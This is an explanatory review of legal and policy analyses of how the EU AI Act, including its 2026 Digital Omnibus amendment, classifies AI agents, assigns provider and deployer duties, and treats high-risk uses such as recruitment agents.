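# Legal and policy analyses of AI agents under the EU AI Act since 2025

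## The AI Act's basic categories and who has analysed agents

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It binds companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market or whose systems produce output for use there. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. It requires transparency about some other uses and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

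An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, with limited human involvement. The 2024 text of the Act does not contain the term. It entered the law in July 2026 through an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A new Annex XIV lists codes for the bodies that test and certify high-risk systems, and the last code covers "other emerging AI technologies", with "Agentic AI" as the only example. The entry does not define agents or attach any duty to them, so lawyers and policy researchers have to work out how the rules for AI in general apply to agents.

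Analysts disagree about why the 2024 text omits agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call the omission a deliberate choice: legislators defined AI by what it does so that they would not have to revise the definition with every new design. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) stress that the Act came before agents were in wide use. In their view, it assumes that a system has clear boundaries at release, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company involved has a distinct role, and agents strain all three assumptions. Both accounts can be right, since a broad definition may cover agents while the duties attached to it fit them badly. The drafters did consider some interaction between machines, since Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems.

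### What an agent does

The word "agent" is used in different ways. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on the Commission's help site for the Act, finds broad agreement only that an agent takes in information from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. Nannini and colleagues give a fuller description, in which an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside software, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (for example, by sending an email or making a payment) and adjusts its plan to the results.

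For example, a recruiter might instruct an agent to arrange interviews with the five best applicants for a job in accounts. An orchestrator, the software layer that splits the task and combines the results, sends the applications to a subagent, which screens the CVs and ranks the candidates. The orchestrator then calls a tool, the company's calendar software, to find free hours, books the interviews and drafts the emails. If a candidate declines, it changes the plan and invites the next one. The orchestrator, the subagent and the calendar together form an agent chain, and the recruiter may see none of the steps in between.

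Two kinds of software alternate in such a chain. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, describe a loop in which a large language model assesses the situation and proposes the "next best action", and ordinary software then executes it. The model's proposal is probabilistic, so the same instruction can lead to different actions. The execution is mostly deterministic, because a calendar or a payment system accepts only requests in a fixed format. A person may approve each action ("human in the loop") or only supervise the whole operation ("on the loop").

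Hacker and Holweg write that developers divide work among several agents mainly for economic reasons, because a narrow agent costs less to build and test and can be reused in other projects. The orchestrator also keeps a shared memory, passes easy tasks to cheaper models, and can have one agent check another's work or pause for human approval.

Two protocols make it easier to connect the parts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to reach outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which began at Google, lets agents exchange messages and tasks. With such protocols, the subagent that ranks the CVs may belong to a different company from the orchestrator. Nugteren concentrates on this situation in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, because no single company then sees the whole chain.

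### Systems, models and the companies responsible for them

Article 3 defines the Act's terms, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces it in full. The Act mainly regulates AI systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Such outputs include a ranking of applicants and a decision to book an interview.

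Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can form part of many different systems. The Act never defines "AI model" by itself. Hacker and Holweg take it to mean the trained mathematical artefact. They rely on recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. GPT-3.5 was a model in this sense, and the original ChatGPT was a system built on it.

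Article 3(66) defines a GPAI system as an AI system that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other AI systems. A general assistant that writes, searches and books travel fits this description. An agent confined to recruitment is more naturally classed as an ordinary AI system, even if it runs on the same model.

The Act ties a system's risk level largely to its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A model has no such purpose of its own, so the Act regulates it separately.

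Duties fall on companies and other bodies according to their roles:

- A **provider** develops an AI system or GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. Payment makes no difference.
- A **downstream provider** is the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. The model may be its own or another company's.
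- A **deployer** uses an AI system under its authority. Someone who uses an agent privately, to plan a holiday for instance, is not a deployer.

Suppose a company trains a language model and offers it to developers in the EU. That company is the provider of a GPAI model. A software firm builds the recruitment agent on that model and sells it under its own brand, which makes the firm both the provider of an AI system and a downstream provider. A supermarket chain that uses the agent to hire staff is the deployer. One company can hold several of these roles at once. The Act also recognises importers, distributors, authorised representatives and product manufacturers. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps the operator roles in general and does not focus on agents.

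The definition of a provider depends on two events. *Placing on the market* is the first supply of a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. *Putting into service* is the supply of a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use, for its intended purpose. If the supermarket chain writes its own recruitment agent and never offers it to anyone else, it puts the agent into service without placing it on the market. By doing so under its own name, it becomes both provider and deployer. The same holds if it commissions the agent from a contractor, because the definition includes a body that "has an AI system" developed.

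Hacker and Holweg point out that only AI systems, not models, can be put into service and have deployers. A company that uses a bare model to build an agent is therefore not the model's deployer. The allocation of roles becomes contested when several companies' agents call one another. *Mind The Gap* (2026), which compares legal frameworks with how agents technically work, even claims that the separation of provider and deployer "collapses".

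### Chapter III and Chapter V

Most of the duties that matter for agents are in two parts of the Act. Chapter III covers high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the recruitment agent would normally qualify under Article 6(2). Analysts disagree about how far the high-risk category covers agents without such a specific purpose.

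Articles 9 to 15 require the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. The provider must also give deployers usable instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements, and in some cases an outside body must take part. European harmonised standards will set out the requirements in technical detail, and a provider who follows a standard after its citation in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform. Deployers have fewer duties, chiefly to follow the instructions and monitor the system in use. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Chapter III.

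Chapter V applies to providers of GPAI models, however the models are later used. All providers must document the model, follow rules on copyright, and give companies that build on it the information they need for their own compliance. The heaviest duties concern models with systemic risk, meaning those with capabilities at or near the frontier. The Act presumes such capabilities when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of computation, and the Commission can also designate models. According to the Commission's help site, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them.

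For the recruitment agent, the model company has duties under Chapter V and the software firm has duties under Chapter III. A company that builds an agent on its own model can have both sets of duties, because under recital 97 the obligations for models continue to apply alongside those for systems.

Many agents will fall outside Chapter III. Nannini and colleagues place a typical customer-service agent, which answers questions and processes refunds, mainly under Article 50, the transparency rule that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 5's prohibitions apply to every agent, and the Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people especially relevant.

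### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act applies in stages, and the Omnibus changed the start date of the high-risk duties, the stage that matters most for high-risk agents. The EU adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, days before those duties were due to begin.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions |
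| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date, with Article 50 and the Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Chapter III duties for AI in products covered by Annex I |

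Model providers had legal duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113, which applied Chapter V from August 2025 but not Article 101, the provision on fines.

According to Recital 40 of the Omnibus, Chapter III was delayed because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that have to enforce it were late. The legislators expected compliance to cost much more without them. The requirements remain in the law, so a company that designs a recruitment agent now knows the legal text it will have to meet, but not yet the full set of technical standards.

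Under a transitional rule in Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when Chapter III begins to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, one lawfully sold unit is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells its recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore keep supplying the unchanged product to new customers under this exemption. If the vendor later swapped the underlying model or connected new tools, it would have to assess whether the change was significant. Systems intended for use by public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

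The Omnibus also changed rules on supervision and on the duties that pass between successive providers under Article 25(2), so an analysis of agents written before July 2026 can be out of date on these rules as well as on the Act's timetable.

### Who has analysed agents under the Act

*Ahead of the Curve*, by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, was an early study published in June 2025 by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Staes-Polet had presented the draft that April in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, where he described agents as GPAI models with added "scaffolding", such as access to tools, and concluded that Chapters III and V can both apply. Oueslati and Staes-Polet used a literature review and expert interviews to assign measures to model providers, system providers and deployers, with a particular responsibility for model providers.

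Later authors build on that report. *Regulating AI Agents* extends it, and two of the paper's three authors, Kathrin Gardhouse and Oueslati, work at The Future Society. The two also wrote a shorter version, *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, for the magazine Tech Policy Press in May 2026. Nannini and colleagues quote the 2025 report's doubts about technical standards, and Nugteren takes up its argument for a wider high-risk list. Agreement among these texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among groups that had worked separately.

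Professional bodies and law firms have contributed shorter texts. The Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published a brief on systemic risks from agentic AI in October 2025. The committee regards the Act as a strong foundation with gaps and wants oversight to become continuous, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). The law firm Steptoe emphasises in *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* how much EU law already covers agents, including data protection and cybersecurity rules.

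| Author | Date | Kind of text | Method | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oueslati and Staes-Polet (The Future Society) | June 2025 | Think-tank report | Literature review, expert interviews | How does the Act apply, and who along the chain should do what? |
| ACM Europe committee | October 2025 | Policy brief | Review of EU rules for gaps | Do the rules meet the systemic risks of agents? |
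| *Mind The Gap* | March 2026 | Preprint | Comparison of legal frameworks with agent technology | Where does the law lag behind the technology? |
| Gardhouse and colleagues | March 2026, since revised | Legal preprint | Analysis of the Act and its institutions against five governance challenges | Can the Act govern agents effectively? |
| Nannini and colleagues | 7 April 2026 | Preprint | Documentary research on laws, draft standards and codes | What must the provider of an agent do to comply? |
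| Hacker and Holweg | April 2026 | Working paper, version 1 | Legal and technical classification; contract-law analysis | How should the law treat highly autonomous AI? |
| Nugteren (Mila) | 2026, after 19 May | Policy brief | Policy analysis informed by an expert workshop | How can the Act work when different providers' agents interact? |
| Steptoe | – | Law-firm note | Overview of applicable EU law | Which rules already bind companies that use agents? |
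| European Commission | July 2026 version | Official FAQ | Explanation of the Act's existing terms | Does the Act cover agents? |

The longest studies of the Act in this group are preprints and working papers. Published journal articles on agents often concern related fields. Gardhouse and colleagues list, among others, Christoph Busch's 2025 article on consumer law in the *German Law Journal* and Maarten Herbosch's 2025 article on liability in the *North Carolina Journal of Law & Technology*. Another study, by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo at the University of Bologna, addresses the Act directly, and Nugteren draws on it when she discusses autonomy and high-risk status.

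Gardhouse and colleagues offer the broadest analysis, assessing how well the Act addresses unreliable performance, misuse, privacy, equity and human oversight, and whether regulators have the powers and staff to enforce it. Hacker and Holweg, a lawyer and a business-school professor, want oversight to focus on the orchestration layer. Half of their paper is about whether contracts that agents conclude are valid.

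Nannini and his eight co-authors come closest to the daily work of compliance. They draw on seven main draft standards, but only the one on quality management had gone through public enquiry when they wrote. The text of the other six was confidential, so they inferred from the Act what those standards would have to contain, and they label these statements as predictions. They wrote before the Omnibus was law and worked from the Commission's proposals of November 2025, so their account of the timetable needs correction. Their reading of the core requirements is less out of date, since the Omnibus did not reword Article 9 or Articles 12 to 15.

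Maartje Nugteren wrote her brief as a policy fellow at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. She also works on responsible AI at Microsoft AI, whose parent company is subject to the Act. To show that safe components can combine into an unsafe whole, she cites *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a 2024 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. In their experiment, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, against under 3% for either model alone. The study concerns people who combine models on purpose, so it is weaker evidence about agents that meet in ordinary business and go wrong by accident.

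In its FAQ, the Commission does not treat agents as a separate category. It considers the definitions of AI system and GPAI model sufficient to cover them, but calls its views on agents "only preliminary". In May 2026 it followed with more detailed draft guidelines on high-risk classification and on transparency, and consulted on them until June. Nugteren reports that both drafts address agentic systems.

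## How agents are classified as models, systems and high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for models and systems, so classifying an agent starts with deciding which it is. The main analyses agree that an agent is normally an AI system that contains a model. They disagree much more about when an agent without a fixed use is high-risk.

### Testing an agent against Article 3(1)

According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The recruitment agent, for example, is machine-based, has some autonomy, and has an explicit objective because the recruiter told it to arrange interviews with the five best applicants. They read the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" as covering everything from an agent that asks for confirmation before each action to one that finishes the task alone.

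Under the definition, a system also "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Agents adapt when they learn from the text they are given, build up memories or adjust their actions after feedback. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a recruitment agent that retains no data from one vacancy to the next would still qualify.

The core of the definition is inference, meaning that the system has to work out from its input how to produce an output. Recital 12 distinguishes this from basic data processing. The language model that ranks the CVs infers in this sense, but the calendar software would not be an AI system on its own because it only returns a list of free hours.

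Article 3(1) gives "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples of outputs and does not mention actions, such as sending an email. Hacker and Holweg count actions as outputs too, because the list is not exhaustive and each action follows from text or numbers that the model has produced. They point to Moreau and Henning for a different view. The disagreement hardly affects the recruitment agent, because it decides whom to invite before it books anything, and decisions are on the list.

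### Why an agent is more than its model

The definition of a system does not by itself prevent an agent from also being a GPAI model. Hacker and Holweg argue that the Act's structure rules this out, because only systems have deployers, are put into service, fall into the four risk categories and undergo conformity assessment. If the recruitment agent were just a model, the supermarket chain that uses it would have none of a deployer's duties, such as monitoring its operation.

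This argument alone is nearly circular, because it assumes that an agent is something a company deploys. Recital 97 supplies the missing reason. It says that a model becomes a system when components such as a user interface are added, and an agent already has such components. Recitals do not bind courts, but courts often use them to interpret the articles.

The way computer scientists use the two words points in the same direction. In the notation that Hacker and Holweg borrow from a standard textbook, a model is a function:

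y = f(x; θ)

The function turns an input x into an output y using the parameters θ, which are numbers set during training. An agent calls this function many times. After each call, other software carries out the proposed step and adds the result to the next input x. The planning loop, the tools and the permissions are outside the function.

In its FAQ, the European Commission reaches the same result more cautiously. It writes that an agent will "typically" contain at least a GPAI model and be an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission finds it hard to be more precise because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of artefacts. Developers call some code libraries agents although they have no finished interface, and their status is less certain. Other agents run on small, specialised models that may not qualify as GPAI models. Under the Commission's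 indicative test, a GPAI model needs more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations of training and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. If an agent's model does not meet this test, nobody has Chapter V duties for it, but the agent is still an AI system.

An agent with broad abilities is also a GPAI system. Hacker and Holweg stress that Article 3(66) defines these systems by capability, so a general assistant remains one even if a deployer restricts it to booking travel. They think the label has little practical effect, because Chapter V binds model providers and the high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose.

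### Retrieval, scaffolding and memory

Some parts of an agent work so closely with the model that it is harder to tell where the model ends. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Hacker and Holweg assign it to the system because retrieval changes the input x but leaves the parameters θ unchanged. They also argue that if retrieval belonged to the model, a company that connected a new document store might become the provider of a GPAI model, and they do not believe legislators wanted Chapter V duties to pass on so easily.

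The same reasoning applies to scaffolding, the code that gives the model its tools, plans and permissions. Hacker and Holweg read the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models to mean that neither orchestration nor tool-calling makes a company a model provider. The reasoning also covers memory, because the notes that the recruitment agent saves about earlier vacancies enter the model as input when the agent reads them later. If the vendor used those notes to retrain the model, θ would change, and the vendor would be modifying the model itself.

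Drawing the line between model and system at the parameters is simple, but it makes the tools and permissions that let an agent act part of the system, and systems carry heavy duties only for high-risk uses. Hacker and Holweg examine whether the Act needs a separate regime for "base agents", general frameworks that many companies build into their own products. One of their examples is an agent for evaluating people, which customers could use for hiring, school admissions or medical triage. Another writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. It could be efficient to assess the risks of such products once, at the source, as the Act already does for models. The gap is clearest for the update agent, because it matches no category in Annex I or Annex III and the company that assembled it is usually not a model provider.

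They nevertheless see no urgent need for a new category. They think most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which Chapter V already covers, and that another layer of duties would burden the small companies that build agents. They also say that liability law and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, deal with part of the remaining risk. The Chapter V argument is weaker for agents built on small models because, as they acknowledge, such a model may fall below the Chapter V thresholds even though the finished agent is as risky as one built on a much larger model.

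### One company with two sets of duties

A company that sells an agent built on its own GPAI model has duties under Chapter V, and also under Chapter III if the agent is high-risk. Chapter V applies even if the company never sells the model separately, because under recital 97 the model counts as placed on the market along with the agent.

The duties are cumulative because they address different risks. Recital 110 concerns dangers that grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and Hacker and Holweg argue that it is cheaper and more effective to address these in the model than in every product built on it. Whether an agent treats job applicants unfairly depends on how a particular product uses the model, and the provider of that product is better placed to test for this.

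The total obligations are not reduced when one company supplies the model and another the agent. The agent's provider then has to obtain the model's documentation and, as Nannini and colleagues explain, account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management.

### Article 6 and the exemption for minor tasks

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its field of use, not its architecture. An agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes may share a model and design, but Nannini and colleagues point out that only the first must meet the requirements of Chapter III.

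The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed official reading of these rules. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the consultation was extended from 23 June to 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. It appears not to have published one by early October. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from them, so a provider that departs from them should keep a record of its reasons.

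Annex III covers only specific uses within its eight areas. A university chatbot that answers general questions about admission works in the area of education without falling under any listed use. For systems that do fall under one, Article 6(3) contains an exemption. The provider can treat the system as not high-risk if it intends the system only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications
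- improve the result of an activity that a person has already completed, such as a finished text
- detect patterns or deviations in past human decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grades, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files.

The provider itself assesses whether a system is exempt from high-risk classification, and meeting one of the conditions is enough. The European Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly because the exemption limits rules that protect fundamental rights. Sorting applications by school year is a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking them is not. A system that gives a caseworker the relevant legal provisions is doing preparatory work, but one that recommends a decision plays too large a part in the outcome to qualify.

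A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or health. Predicting which people will do a job well is profiling, but grouping them by age or height may not be.

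Under the draft, human approval does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its field of use. It can only help to show that the system's own task is minor. A vendor therefore cannot avoid Chapter III by adding a button for the recruiter to confirm the agent's ranking.

Second, a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent into harmless parts. If several AI systems together "materially influence an individual decision", the European Commission assesses them as one system, and it expressly applies this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. On its own, a subagent that only converts CVs into a table might qualify for the exemption, but not when the table is used for a ranking. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as leaving only a limited exception for genuinely separable components.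 Whether a subagent is also a separate system with its own provider is a different question, about how roles are allocated.

The draft is not entirely consistent on this point. Paragraph 75 applies the combined assessment only where the linked components serve an intended high-risk purpose, but paragraph 90 could mean that any part of an agentic system loses the exemption, regardless of its influence on the decision. Paragraph 90 refers to paragraph 72, which concerns a different subject, so the Commission probably meant to cite paragraph 75, which sets the narrower rule.

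### When a general-purpose agent is high-risk

Hacker and Holweg, who wrote a month before the draft guidelines, would not class a general-purpose agent as high-risk just because it could perform a high-risk task. Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for the listed purposes, and in their view a provider must have directed its system at one of them specifically. For example, an office assistant that reads documents, sends emails and works with any software its customers connect would not be high-risk if its provider never mentioned recruitment, even if it could rank job applicants when asked. They also rely on Article 25(1)(c), under which a general-purpose system becomes high-risk when someone changes its purpose to a high-risk one. That rule would be unnecessary if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

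Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, the assistant's classification depends on how the provider presents it in the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses. This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

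A disclaimer alone does not keep an AI assistant from being classified as high-risk. If the terms of service prohibit using the assistant for recruitment but a video on the provider's website shows it choosing between applicants, it is high-risk. The provider has to describe any limits on use clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte concludes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that this considerably expands providers' obligations.

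Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the paragraph a little more strictly than its text supports. They say a disclaimer fails where the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. In the draft itself, feasibility matters when the provider has not excluded those uses, and a disclaimer fails when the provider's presentation allows for or promotes uses the provider claims to exclude. The difference affects a capable assistant whose provider rules out recruitment everywhere and never advertises it. Under the draft's wording, this assistant would stay outside the high-risk class even though it could easily rank applicants.

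Paragraph 12 is compatible with part of Hacker and Holweg's argument. It does not make Article 25(1)(c) redundant, because that article still covers customers who use an assistant for recruitment after the provider has effectively excluded that use. Their redundancy argument therefore refutes only the claim that all general-purpose systems are high-risk, which the Commission does not make. Hacker and Holweg recommend that especially cautious providers exclude high-risk uses, but on the Commission's reading this exclusion is necessary.

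The draft is more open to challenge on the definition of intended purpose. Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider has specified, and a provider who does not mention recruitment has not specified it. Paragraph 12 also infers what a provider intends from what is reasonably foreseeable, although the Act uses foreseeability to define misuse, which lies outside the intended purpose. The Commission's best answer is that a customer who gives a recruitment task to an assistant advertised for "any task" is using it as advertised. This is persuasive when the advertising is that broad, but less so when a provider only describes general functions such as reading and writing documents.

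Courts have dealt with similar questions in product-safety law. Hacker and Holweg report that, for products with both medical and other uses, Germany's Federal Court of Justice follows the manufacturer's stated purpose only if that purpose is unambiguous and not arbitrary, and a non-medical use is plausible. Paragraph 12 treats contradictory descriptions similarly but goes further where the provider has said nothing.

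The prohibitions in Article 5 depend less on the provider's stated purpose. For subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring, Hacker and Holweg think it is enough that a system can behave in the prohibited way. That reading is too broad, at least for manipulation, because Article 5(1)(a) requires that a system "deploys" such techniques, with the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour and a reasonable likelihood of significant harm. A user could probably get most capable assistants to write a manipulative message, so a test based on capability alone would ban nearly all of them.

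### Intended purpose or an inventory of actions

The classification of AI uses was already uncertain before the debate about agents began. In 2023, the German initiative appliedAI examined 106 uses of AI and found the classification of about 40 per cent of them unclear. This figure is mainly of historical interest because it predates both the Act's final text and the draft guidelines.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make the problem harder because the provider has to settle the intended purpose before release, while a general-purpose agent adapts to whatever its users ask, so the context of use is difficult to know in advance. They consider it unsettled whether a provider can avoid Annex III by how it describes the agent, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use it. If the description were enough, agents with serious effects on people could escape the Act's main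 requirements. They welcome paragraph 12 as "much-needed clarity", but it does not fully solve the problem, because an agent may still accept a high-risk task that its provider has carefully excluded, and responsibility may then move to the deployer.

Nannini and colleagues are more confident that providers can classify their agents. They advise a provider to make a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people before classifying it. They say the rules that apply then depend on the field in which the agent works, the kinds of external action it performs and the people whose rights it affects. They illustrate the method with nine common categories of agent.

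| Category | Typical actions | Usual position under the AI Act | What can make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers questions, processes refunds | Article 50 | Use in credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews | High-risk under Annex III | Already high-risk |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Article 50 | None listed |
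| Finance and accounting | Processes invoices, triggers payments | No AI Act rule listed | Assessment of creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Contacts customers, creates content | Article 50 | None listed |
| Research | Searches sources, writes summaries | Article 50 | Use in high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Monitors, restarts and repairs systems | No AI Act rule listed | Management of critical infrastructure |
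| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | High-risk under Annex I | Already high-risk |
| Personal assistant | Manages email, books travel | Article 50 | None listed |

Nannini and colleagues mark the whole healthcare category as high-risk "by definition" because medical devices fall under Annex I. This is too broad, since the category's listed actions include appointment scheduling. Elsewhere they correctly explain that a clinical agent comes under Annex I if its intended purpose makes it a medical device, and that it is high-risk if the device also needs a third-party assessment. A scheduling agent would usually meet neither condition.

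They also propose using the categories while an agent is running. Software would file each proposed action under a type of decision, a business process and a field. For example, an email rejecting an applicant would be filed under the decision "rejection of a candidate", the process "screening" and the field "recruitment", and it would inherit the legal rules and risk level recorded for each. The software could then combine this information with live data, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether a person must approve the email.

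An inventory works well for an agent with a known job. It is much less useful for classifying the office assistant, because reading files and sending emails are part of almost every activity in Annex III and a great many outside it. Nannini and colleagues recognise this difficulty for general-purpose platforms, and advise providers either to exclude high-risk uses by both contract and technical means or to design the platform for the strictest rules they can foresee. Their position is therefore closer to that of Gardhouse and colleagues than it first appears. The two groups disagree mainly about how many agents have uses that a provider can list before release.

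The method also has a legal limit, because an inventory records what an agent does and can do, while Article 3(12) concerns what its provider intends. An inventory can still expose a description that does not match the product. A provider that excludes recruitment but ships a ready-made connection to applicant-tracking software would struggle to defend the exclusion under paragraph 12. An inventory also helps with the exemption in Article 6(3), which depends on the tasks the provider intends for the system.

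### Three cases

An agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is the clearest case of a high-risk system. Nannini and colleagues place it under Annex III, point 4(a), which covers systems for recruitment and selection, regardless of how its provider describes the technology. The exemption from high-risk classification does not apply, because the agent profiles applicants by evaluating them from their personal data. The agent remains high-risk even if one subagent produces the ranking and another drafts the invitations, or if the recruiter approves the final list.

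A more limited version could be exempt. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that extracts data from university applications, sorts them into fixed categories and flags duplicates without making any admission decisions. By analogy, a recruitment tool limited to those tasks would probably qualify. It would lose the exemption if the vendor later connected it to a subagent that scores candidates. There is also a good argument that an agent that only books interviews at times when everyone is free is not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues would classify it as high-risk if it scheduled interviews based on applicants' attributes.

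**An on-the-job training agent.** The supermarket chain might use an agent to teach new employees how to run a checkout. The agent explains each step, sets exercises and makes them harder as the employee improves. Annex III, point 3, covers certain uses in "educational and vocational training institutions". The European Commission interprets this phrase broadly to include adult education and training that does not lead to a formal qualification. However, an employer that trains its own staff is not obviously such an institution. Even in a training institution, the Commission would not treat continuous feedback that supports learning as high-risk. The basic version of this agent is therefore probably not high-risk.

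Small changes could alter the agent's classification. If it works in a vocational school and its marks count towards an apprentice's qualification, it evaluates learning outcomes under point 3(b). If it decides which employees enter an external training programme, it may fall under point 3(a), since the Commission includes systems that match employees with vocational courses. Point 4(b) covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or help to decide on promotion and dismissal, so it would cover an agent designed to send exercise results to managers for those purposes. An inventory is useful because every version may give the same explanations and exercises, and the only visible difference may be a connection to the personnel system.

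A property company might use an agent to read hundreds of leases, extract the rent and notice periods and flag unusual clauses. This is legal work, but Annex III, point 8(a), covers systems intended to help judicial authorities, or those acting on their behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution. A property company that reviews its own contracts is acting for itself, not for a judicial authority. The European Commission makes the same distinction when it explains that an accounting firm searching for money laundering under its own legal duties does not act on behalf of the police.

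The lease agent would therefore normally be outside the high-risk class. Whether it has transparency duties under Article 50 depends on how it interacts with people and what content it generates. The classification changes if the vendor offers the agent to courts or arbitrators for deciding tenancy disputes. It can also change if the agent assesses whether individual tenants can afford the rent, because Annex III, point 5(b), covers the creditworthiness of natural persons. Assessing only a company's finances is outside that category.

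Under paragraph 12, the way a vendor advertises this agent could affect its classification. A vendor that sells it to property companies for lease review has described a narrow purpose. If the vendor instead offers it to "all legal professionals" for "any legal analysis", the description includes judges, and the agent could become high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes judicial use.

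## Who is provider and who is deployer when agents call other agents

A company is the provider or deployer of a particular AI system, so assigning these roles in an agent chain requires knowing how many AI systems the chain contains. The Act has no rule for counting them, and the definition in Article 3(1) fits both individual agents and whole chains. For example, a subagent that ranks CVs meets the definition by itself because it infers an output from its input. The whole recruitment chain, which turns applications into booked interviews, also meets it.

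Other provisions show that one AI system can contain another. Article 3(66) refers to GPAI systems suitable "for integration in other AI systems". Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and lists an AI system among the things a supplier may contribute. A subagent can therefore be both a system of its own and part of a larger one.

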